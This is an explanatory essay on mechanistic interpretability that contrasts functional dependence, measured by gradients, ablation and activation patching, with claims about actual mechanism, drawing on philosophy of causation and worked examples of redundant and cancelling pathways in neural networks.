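# Functional dependence and actual mechanism in explanations of neural networks

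## What sensitivity measures show and what a claim about mechanism adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe its task as turning a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change something inside a network, or calculate what a very small change would do, and record how much the output changes. Such experiments establish functional dependence, meaning that the output would change if a given input or internal part changed in a stated way.

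An explanation of how the network works goes beyond dependence and describes a mechanism, meaning the organised parts and activities that actually produce a behaviour on a given input. Philosophers of science have argued at length over what this definition requires. Evidence of dependence often supports a claim about mechanism, but it is sometimes badly misleading.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights learned in training and fixed afterward. The results, called activations, vary with the input. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass.

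Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and maintains a running vector, or list of numbers, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it through two kinds of component: attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Stripped of its notation, the equation that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give for each layer is:

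stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token that might come next.

Because components add to the stream, the output of any one of them can influence any later one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore describe the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A pathway is a chain of connected components in that graph, running from the input to the output or from one component to the output. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. The most studied circuit is for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the small language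 model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, acknowledge that "circuit" is an operational term, meaning a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and that the subgraph found depends on the search method.

### Gradients, ablations and patches

The gradient is the rate at which one output changes under a very small change in an input or activation. The Jacobian is the table of such rates for many outputs. Both describe the network only very near its current state. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that such local measures can misstate a component's importance when the network is highly nonlinear. Researchers commonly multiply the gradient by the activation to get from a rate to an amount. Attribution patching uses a similar product to estimate the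 results of the larger interventions described below.

Ablation makes a large change instead of an infinitesimal one. The experimenter replaces a component's activation and lets the model finish its forward pass. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input. Zero is an arbitrary point and may lie far from anything the model normally computes with, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, so they preserve whatever is constant, such as routine grammatical processing.

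In activation patching, the experimenter deliberately chooses the replacement activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose completion is "Rome". The experimenter saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation has something to do with the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the experiment cannot identify components that deal only with what the prompts share.

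Patching can also be done in two directions. Noising inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, which tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a component produces the answer only when it receives both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back because B is still corrupted.

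Changing one component of a network may also change the outputs of later components, so its total effect can differ from its direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or alter the drug's action. The drug's total effect includes the effects of the extra aspirin. Its direct effect is the difference the drug makes when aspirin intake is held fixed. McGrath and colleagues apply the distinction to transformers. An ordinary ablation measures a total effect, since the change spreads through all the later layers. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the component and resets every other activation to its original value, so that the output reflects only what the component wrote into the residual stream.

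### A case in which the measures agree

Suppose a network has one input x, one internal part h and one output y, where h = 3x and y = 2h. On the input x = 1, h is 3 and the output is 6. The gradient of y with respect to h is 2, and multiplying it by the activation gives 2 × 3 = 6. Setting h to 0 lowers the output by the same amount, from 6 to 0.

Patching also agrees with the gradient. On the input x = 2 the activation is 6, and inserting it into the run on x = 1 raises the output from 6 to 12, which is what the network produces for x = 2. The gradient predicts this rise, since 2 × (6 − 3) = 6. If the average of h over some dataset were 1, mean ablation would lower the output by 4 instead of 6, and the gradient predicts this too, since 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The measures agree as long as they use the same replacement value. Total and direct effect coincide because nothing lies between h and y.

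This result depends on three features of the network. There is only one pathway, so no other part can counteract h or take over its role when h is removed. The computation is linear, so the rate of 2 at h = 3 stays the same all the way down to h = 0. And no other component responds to the intervention. Each of the harder cases lacks one of these features.

A real transformer never has only a single pathway, because the residual stream carries information around every component, so any agreement between noising and denoising must have another explanation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two give the same number if the effect of the patched component and the effect of everything that bypasses it are additive. This is guaranteed when the downstream computation is linear, or when the change of prompt leaves either the component or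 its bypass unaffected. If the change affects both only slightly, the discrepancy is small.

They then ranked the attention heads of several models separately for each direction of patching. On a grammatical task in which the paired prompts differ by a single word, the two rankings for the smallest version of GPT-2 had a rank correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification in the medium-sized version, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.15. The two directions can therefore agree closely in a language model, but an experimenter who has patched in only one direction cannot know whether they do.

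### Dependence, contribution and role

Even perfect agreement between the measures at x = 1 doesn't show whether the internal part h depends on x. Suppose h is replaced with a part that equals 3 for every input, and so carries no information about x. On x = 1, the output is still 6, gradient times activation is still 6, and zeroing h still removes 6. Patching in the activation from x = 2 distinguishes the two networks, because it raises the original network's output to 12 but leaves the altered network's at 6.

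Researchers who report such numbers may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Dependence:** the output would change if this part changed.
- **Contribution:** this part was active and contributed to the output on this input.
- **Role:** this part does such-and-such a job, for instance tripling the input or detecting a repeated name.

Dependence can hold without contribution. Run the original network on x = 0. The gradient at h is still 2, and setting h to 1 would raise the output to 2, but h is 0 and adds nothing to the output. (Contribution needs a reference level, here zero. Measured against a run in which h is 3, the same activation lowers the output by 6.)

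Showing that components contribute to a task does not establish what role they play in it, as experiments on full-sized language models illustrate. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same number and type, so the circuits did contribute. But ablating the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one of the two search methods and 5.4 with the other. A researcher who had tested only the addition circuit, and only on addition, might have concluded that its components were the ones that add. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, though few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

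If patching an activation leaves the output unchanged, the experiment has found no dependence under that particular intervention, which is a weaker result than showing that the activation has no role. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, goes further in describing a patching experiment with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. It says that if the patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the result. With the component that needs both A and B, the patched activation can hold exactly the relevant information and have no effect because its partner is missing.

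*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction using the example of refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If editing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, the experimenter can conclude that the edit affects refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new attempts to bypass refusal. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly separates the claim that a component supports a behaviour from the claim that a higher-level model describes the computation.

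Calling an explanation "mechanistic" does not guarantee that it identifies a causal mechanism. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four uses of the term among researchers. The narrowest technical use requires causal mechanisms that explain at least part of how the network gets from input to output through its internal representations. A broader use covers any inspection of a model's internals, even one that does not establish cause and effect.

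Pearl observes that doctors can rarely test the same patient both with and without treatment, so they have to estimate one of the outcomes. McGrath and colleagues note that people who study neural networks are in nearly the opposite position, because they know every parameter, can read every activation, and can repeat the same run with any intervention they like. Dependence is therefore easy to establish. The difficulty is in deciding which measurement supports which claim, and when a measured dependence is good evidence of contribution or role.

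### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers often defend an explanation by calling it faithful, but the word has more than one meaning. Circuit faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. For indirect object identification, they usually compare the logits of the two names. If the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 4 in the full model and by 3 with the circuit alone, the circuit has recovered 75 per cent of the difference.

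This score concerns outputs, and it is an imperfect guide even to those. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated search methods had produced for four tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score was higher for the circuit that agreed less often with the full model's answers on fresh prompts. This is partly because the components inside a circuit still receive the replaced signals as inputs, so a circuit can score highly by coping well with artificial conditions.

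An explanation or substitute model is mechanistically faithful if it computes the result in the same way as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms can put a list in order and the result is the same whichever one ran. A circuit can therefore score 100 per cent for circuit faithfulness and still lack mechanistic faithfulness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a related standard, explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations layer by layer as well as its final answer.

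## What philosophers mean by a mechanism, and cases that separate it from dependence

Anyone who calls an explanation mechanistically faithful assumes some account of what a mechanism is. Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts, which differ mainly on how far causation can be reduced to dependence.

### Difference-makers, processes and activities

Interventionism, which James Woodward set out in 2003, is the account closest to laboratory practice in interpretability. Roughly, X is causally relevant to Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X. Craver, Glennan and Povich stress in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that the intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. For example, if a doctor prescribes a drug and bed rest together and the patient recovers, we can't tell whether the drug helped.

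Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, state the stricter condition for X to be a direct cause of Y. Some possible intervention on X must change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. They also give the example of someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Information can likewise be present in a network's activations without the network using it, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network does.

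Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe based their accounts of causation on physical connection rather than dependence. In Salmon's 1984 account, a causal process can carry a mark. A scratched ball is still scratched when it lands after a throw, whereas a shadow distorted by a bump in a wall regains its shape once it passes the bump. Dowe and Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, which processes carry and exchange when they meet. Salmon was struck by outcomes that occur through unlikely routes, such as a goal scored off the referee's head. The deflection probably lowered the chance of a goal, yet it was part of the ball's path to the net.

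Process theories have trouble with prevention. A lock can prevent a burglary, but no energy passes from the lock to the burglary, because there is no burglary to receive it. Craver and colleagues think that causes produce their effects through continuous processes, but they leave inhibition and disconnection as open problems.

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In one of their examples, the synapse, a neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and alter its voltage. The neurons, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. If a diagram shows the mechanism as A → B → C, explaining it means saying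 which activity each arrow stands for. If nobody can say which activity the arrow from B to C stands for, the explanation has a gap, even if experiments have established that C depends on B.

Machamer and colleagues accept that some interactions in fundamental physics may consist only of exchanges of conserved quantities. But a biologist explains why two DNA bases pair up by describing their shapes and weak charges, and saying only that the bases exchanged a conserved quantity would leave most of that out.

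According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, writers in this tradition have mostly described how scientists use the term "mechanism" rather than stating necessary and sufficient conditions for being one. This leaves the practical problem of deciding which of the many parts of an organism or a network belong to the mechanism for a given behaviour.

### Deciding which parts belong

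Carl Craver proposes the mutual manipulability test in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behaviour if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML passes the test because removing it interferes with the retreat, and setting off the retreat with a touch makes it fire.

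The test can also exclude things that change with the behaviour. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform cognitive tasks, but Craver ruled it out as a component because preventing the rise would not stop anyone from performing the task. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes the passage.

Craver defined both halves of the test using Woodward's interventions, and Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that the second half cannot work. The firing of ALML, for example, is part of the worm's retreat, and nobody can change the retreat without also changing some of the activities that make it up. The intervention therefore reaches the parts by a route that bypasses the whole, which Woodward's restriction forbids. They concluded that the test, taken literally, implies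 either that no part ever belongs to a mechanism or that belonging is a form of causation. Most mechanists reject the second option as firmly as the first, because a whole cannot cause its own parts, just as speaking a sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

Craver and colleagues answered in 2021 by dropping interventions on the whole. They describe a behaviour by its input (the touch) and its output (the backward movement), and ask whether a part lies causally between the two. Three experiments together count as sufficient evidence that it does:

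- With the input present, inhibiting the part changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part brings about the output.
- When the input produces the output, the part becomes active.

They add that the activity must be of the same kind, and roughly the same amount, across the experiments. An experimenter can kill ALML by overstimulating it, but brushing the worm's head never drives the neuron that hard, so killing it this way is no evidence of how a touch makes the worm retreat. The same requirement applies to ablation and patching, which can push an activation to values it never takes on ordinary inputs.

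The revised test misses some components, as Craver and colleagues acknowledge. Each human kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one usually makes no measurable difference, even though both were working. A bicycle's bottom bracket, the housing in which the pedal spindle turns, is essential to riding, but it doesn't respond to pedalling, and stimulating it can't drive the bicycle.

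Baumgartner and Casini object that a test which is only sufficient can never show that a part does *not* belong to a mechanism, which the original test was also meant to do. They also construct a case in which the test wrongly includes a part. Two paths run from input to output, and background conditions determine which links work. Under one condition, the input affects the part, which has no effect on the output. Under two others, the part affects the output but is unaffected by the input. If the three experiments are run under different conditions, they all succeed with matching values, even though the input never affects the output through the part. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background constant, blocking the other path, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output.

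Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the revision reduces membership in a mechanism to causal mediation, so that a part belongs if it transmits some of the input's effect on the output. This is a serious loss for philosophers who wanted a distinct, non-causal kind of explanation, but a much smaller one for interpretability researchers, because activation patching is meant to measure mediation. The example with changing background conditions matters more to them, because a language model's background conditions change with every prompt.

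### The pill, two rocks and a spare rock

The simplest dependence test for a cause goes back to Hume, and David Lewis stated its modern form in 1973. If C and E both happened, and E would not have happened without C, then E depends causally on C. Lewis regarded such dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, as Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Three well-known cases show why researchers shouldn't treat it as necessary either.

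The first case comes from Germund Hesslow, who used it in 1976 against theories that causes always raise the probability of their effects. Contraceptive pills promote thrombosis, the formation of blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which promotes it too. With invented figures, suppose 1 woman in 1,000 has a thrombosis in a given year regardless, taking the pill adds 2 to that number, and becoming pregnant adds 4. If half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and none of those who take it do, the rate is 1 + 2 = 3 per 1,000 with the pill and 1 + (½ × 4) = 3 per 1,000 without it.

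Thrombosis does not depend on the pill overall, so the simple test finds no causal relation. That seems wrong, because the pill's chemistry is producing clots in some of the women who take it. In work published in 2001, Christopher Hitchcock distinguishes a net effect from the effects along particular routes. Holding pregnancy fixed isolates the direct route. Among women who would not be pregnant with or without the pill, it raises the rate from 1 to 3. Along the route through pregnancy, it lowers the rate by 2. The net effect of zero is correct for predicting whether there will be more clots overall, but a pharmacologist looking for the mechanism needs the two route effects.

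Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation, which concerns single events, using variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. In Halpern's 2015 version, X is a cause of an outcome when three conditions hold. First, both X and the outcome occurred. Second, changing X would change the outcome if some set of other variables (possibly none) were held at their actual values. Third, X, which may combine several events, includes no unnecessary ones.

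We can apply this to a woman who took the pill, did not become pregnant and had a thrombosis. For simplicity, we assume that she would have become pregnant without the pill, and that either the pill or a pregnancy was enough to cause her thrombosis. She would then have had the thrombosis even without the pill, so by the simple test the pill was not a cause. But if we hold pregnancy at its actual value, "no", and remove the pill, she does not have a thrombosis, so the pill was a cause.

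Overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes act at once, is a harder case. In Mueller's version, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and both rocks shatter it. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken it. By the simple test, then, neither throw was a cause of the shattering, even though both rocks broke the bottle.

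Here freezing variables at their actual values doesn't help, because with Billy's throw held fixed the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. Hitchcock therefore added a weaker test, which also allows an experimenter to set variables off the route to values they did not have, as long as everything along the route stays as it was. Cancelling Billy's throw meets this condition because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle, and without Billy's throw the outcome depends on Suzy's. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the pair of throws is the cause and each throw is part of it. Under an earlier version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005, each throw is a cause by itself.

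Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had been. Philosophers call this preemption. By the simple test, Suzy's throw again made no difference, but this time almost everyone agrees that she broke the bottle and Billy did not. Both refined accounts give the same result. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Holding facts fixed in this way cannot make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle.

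This solution works only if the description of the situation includes a variable for whether each rock hit. If it includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the equations for preemption and overdetermination are identical, so the definition gives the same result for both. The definition identifies causes only relative to a chosen set of variables, and in a neural network the experimenter chooses whether those are single neurons, attention heads or whole layers.

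A process theorist reaches the right answer about the rocks more directly, by checking which rocks passed momentum to the glass. Both did when they hit simultaneously, but only Suzy's did when Billy's arrived late. The pill is harder for a process theorist to explain. It causes clotting through an ordinary chemical process, but it protects against clotting by preventing a pregnancy, and no physical process can run through a pregnancy that never occurred. Accounts based on physical connection and accounts based on dependence each handle cases that the other can't, which is a good reason to treat dependence as evidence about mechanisms rather than as a definition of them.

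### Assuming that effects do not cancel

Someone who can only observe, not intervene, is in a worse position with the pill. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, developed methods for inferring causal diagrams from statistical data. The methods rely on the faithfulness condition, which is that the data contain only the statistical independences implied by the structure of the causal diagram. (This is unrelated to circuit faithfulness or mechanistic faithfulness.) Under this condition, two variables joined by a causal arrow should be correlated.

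In the invented figures above, the pill and thrombosis are independent because the pill's effects through its two routes, +2 and −2, cancel. A standard algorithm that assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes would therefore delete the arrow between them. It would then orient the remaining arrows so that thrombosis appeared to cause pregnancy.

The usual defence is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. If the strengths of the effects came from a smooth probability distribution, the combinations that sum to exactly zero would have probability zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved a result of this kind for linear systems.

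Critics reply that many systems do not get their strengths by chance. A good thermostat runs the heating just hard enough in cold weather to keep a room at 20 degrees, so the indoor temperature is uncorrelated with the weather even though the weather affects it. Holly Andersen argued in 2013 that we should expect evolved organisms to violate the condition regularly, because they keep many internal quantities stable. Another objection is that nobody can distinguish zero from nearly zero with limited data. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues showed in 2013 that near-violations can fill a large share of the possible strengths, even though exact violations fill none.

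The measure-zero argument holds if its assumption does, but that assumption is least plausible for systems that some process has tuned. Training tunes a neural network, and later layers can learn to counteract earlier ones. Interpretability researchers don't have to infer the network's wiring, but they still rely on an informal version of faithfulness whenever they take a small total effect as a sign that a component plays no part.

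### Single transistors and three video games

A part can also make a large difference to a behaviour without having the job that the difference suggests. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. They used a simulation that tracks the state of all 3,510 transistors, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

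The lesion experiment took the transistors one at a time. Jonas and Kording forced a transistor's input high, which leaves it permanently switched on, and then started each game. If the system failed to draw the first frame, they counted the function as lost. Damage to any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for exactly one, while 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip contains.)

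Jonas and Kording found 186 transistors that were each necessary for only one video game. They call it grossly misleading to conclude that one of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", though a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in brain cells might well say the cells were specialised for the behaviour. The transistors carry out simple operations, for example as parts of circuits that add binary numbers, and a game fails when it needs an operation that the damage has spoiled. The dependence is real, and many of these transistors surely contributed in the sense of the previous section. But the experiment does not show what role they played. It identifies entities and an outcome without identifying any of the activities that Machamer and colleagues would want in between.

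The 1,565 transistors without an effect are just as hard to interpret. Some may have been irrelevant to starting a game. But forcing a transistor on will also have no effect if it is already on whenever the program needs it, or if it has a working substitute.

Recording the chip's activity worked no better than damaging it. The switching rates of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they show was directly related to brightness.

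Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have taught them more if they could have controlled which code the processor was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also say that someone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have looked for them. Interpretability researchers can do both, because they write their own prompts and can test a specific hypothesis by patching in a chosen value. The study is therefore a stronger warning against ablating components one by one on a few broad tasks than against intervention in general. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit, so the warning applies to language models too.

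### The same problems in neural networks

Mueller applies the philosophical cases directly to neural networks. Suppose two neurons each raise the activity of a third, which levels off once either of them is active. When both are active, ablating one has almost no effect, and the gradient is also close to zero because the third neuron's activity has plateaued. In the simplest version, the third neuron's activity is the sum of the two inputs, capped at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either leaves the activity at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Both neurons therefore appear unimportant on every single-component measure.

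It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still shows some effect of its own. But researchers had already found preemption, in the form of backup attention heads. A researcher using ablation will find the active head but miss the backup, unless they ablate the active head and then search again.

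Mueller's other problem is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had come. Showing that both links hold therefore doesn't show that the first event made a difference to the last. Halpern gave conditions under which dependence does pass along. One sufficient set is that the first variable can bring about every value of the middle one, and that every causal path from first to last runs through the middle. Individual neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, since so many others act in parallel. The whole residual stream comes closer, but it is too coarse to explain much.

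This creates a dilemma about what to include in a circuit. A rule that keeps only components with a clear effect on the final output will discard those that explain how the important ones got their inputs, but keeping every local dependence would soon make the circuit unreadable. Mueller's example is a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that continues numbered lists. The published circuit included a component in layer 3 that responds to things in succession, but showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with that component's activity as the target instead of the model's next word. This search found a chain from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of number sequences to detectors of increasing sequences. It also returned components that respond to numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts in the dataset.

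Mueller still favours counterfactual methods. A process theory would need some quantity that a transformer conserves, and it is unclear what that could be, whereas interventions on a network are easy and exact. Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, using varied data, and activating silent components as well as ablating active ones. Activating silent components finds spare causes, but it also finds components that *could* produce the behaviour and never do.

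Mueller takes a mechanism to be a causal chain from input to behaviour. Kästner and Crook ask for more in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that researchers should study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by working out what its parts do and how they are organised, since no programmer designed that organisation. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential part of the image will correctly point to the label, which establishes that the classification depends on it but doesn't explain why a written word should outweigh a visible apple. Researchers could explain that once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and they could then predict similar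 mistakes with other labels. Prediction on new inputs is a fair test of whether an explanation goes beyond dependence, and an explanation based on the Donkey Kong transistors would fail it.

Two papers from 2025 disagree about whether a mechanistic explanation has a single correct form. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation by experiment. It also argues that every model has one ideal explanation, given by its internal computation, and that researchers can measure their attempts against it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same process in terms of organs, cells or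 ion channels, depending on what they want to explain or control, and none of these is the only mechanistic level.

Williams and colleagues have the better case on the division into parts, and the levelled-off neurons show why the division matters. Each neuron is redundant on its own, so ablating just one doesn't reveal its role, but ablating the two as a single component shows that the pair is indispensable. Some divisions are still better than others, because any description of the pair has to be right about what happens when one neuron is removed, when both are removed, and when either is active alone.

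## Pathways that cancel: an active neuron with almost no net effect

Two neurons that push the output in opposite directions are each easy to find by ablation. But a neuron that drives both of them can seem to do nothing. Suppose a network copies its input x into two neurons, h1 and h2, and computes

y = 3h1 − 3h2 + x

On x = 1, both neurons are at 1, and the three pathways contribute +3, −3 and +1, so the output is 1. The gradient of y with respect to x is also 1. Setting h1 alone to 0 lowers the output by 3, from 1 to −2, and setting h2 alone to 0 raises it by 3.

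If we add a neuron m that copies x and feeds both h1 and h2, m is active, but setting it to 0 switches off both branches and leaves the output at 1. The gradient of y with respect to m is 3 − 3 = 0. Patching in m's value from x = 2 also has no effect, because the two branches then contribute 6 and −6. The direct effect of m is zero too, because m reaches the output only through h1 and h2, so separating direct from total effects doesn't help.

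A researcher has to intervene on one route at a time to expose m. If h1 receives 0 from m while h2 still receives 1, the output falls to −2. This method, called path patching, replaces a signal along a chosen pathway and leaves it unchanged everywhere else. Andersen, in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, points out that hidden cancellation matters most to scientists still trying to discover the causal diagram, since anyone who already has it can work out which experiment would expose the cancellation. Interpretability researchers have the diagram, but even a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.6 billion pathways to each output. Nobody can patch them all, so a formula for each pathway's share of the output would help.

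### Integrated gradients

One such formula grew out of a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to measure how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. They used a small example to show why the gradient is not enough. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output.

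Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

where α is the fraction of the line covered so far and the gradient is taken at that point. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. In general the scores of all the features add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the total change is the sum of all the small changes along the line.

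Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output on every input must receive the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without this requirement, scores might carry information about a network's architecture. The requirement is sensible for a method that scores inputs, but it means the scores can't be evidence about mechanism. The network with three pathways and a single wire both compute y = x, so x gets a score of 1 in each.

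### From inputs to pathways

The chain rule can recover the missing detail. It writes the gradient of y with respect to x as a sum over all the pathways between them. Each pathway contributes the product of the rates of change along its connections, but integrated gradients uses only the sum.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, kept the terms that pass through one hidden neuron and called the result its conductance. The conductances in any hidden layer add up to the change in output. The neuron m has a conductance of 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues count it as a merit that a hidden unit scores zero if varying it doesn't change the prediction. This is a merit in a measure of net effect, but it also means that conductance cannot reveal cancellation.

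Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, keep every term separate. They start from the fact that the integrated gradients of all the inputs add up to the change in output. They then replace each gradient with its sum over pathways, and move the sum outside the integral so that each pathway has an integral of its own. For a pathway that starts at input i, the result is

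path contribution = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (rate₁ × rate₂ × … × rate_L) dα

where each rate is the gradient of one neuron with respect to the neuron before it. In the worked example, with a baseline of 0, the rates never change. The pathway through m and h1 contributes 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, the one through m and h2 contributes −3, and the direct one contributes 1.

These contributions add up exactly to the change in output, however the pathways are grouped. In a layered network, each pathway passes through one neuron in each layer, so grouping the pathways by their neuron in a given layer counts every contribution exactly once. Grouping them by input, or by the connections between two layers, only rearranges the same terms. If some connections skip a layer, the pathways that skip it form their own group.

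Because the totals agree, researchers can compare the amount of cancellation at different levels. Liu and colleagues divide the gross contribution, which is the sum of the absolute values of the contributions, by the absolute value of the net contribution. In the example, this cancellation factor is (3 + 3 + 1) / 1 = 7. A factor of 1 means that nothing cancels. The pathways through m have a gross contribution of 6 and a net contribution of 0, so m has no finite factor.

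Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for a single pathway is mathematically equivalent to one that Lu, Mardziel and colleagues introduced in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). An LSTM is an earlier type of language model that reads a text one word at a time. In a sentence such as "The boys near the tree run", the model has to match the verb to "boys" and not to "tree". Lu and colleagues found that the nearer noun made its own contribution in the opposite direction, along the equivalent pathway, rather than weakening the subject's contribution. When the nearer noun's contribution was larger, the model could choose the wrong verb. Measuring only the net effect could not have shown whether the subject's contribution was weakened or opposed.

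### A product shared between two inputs

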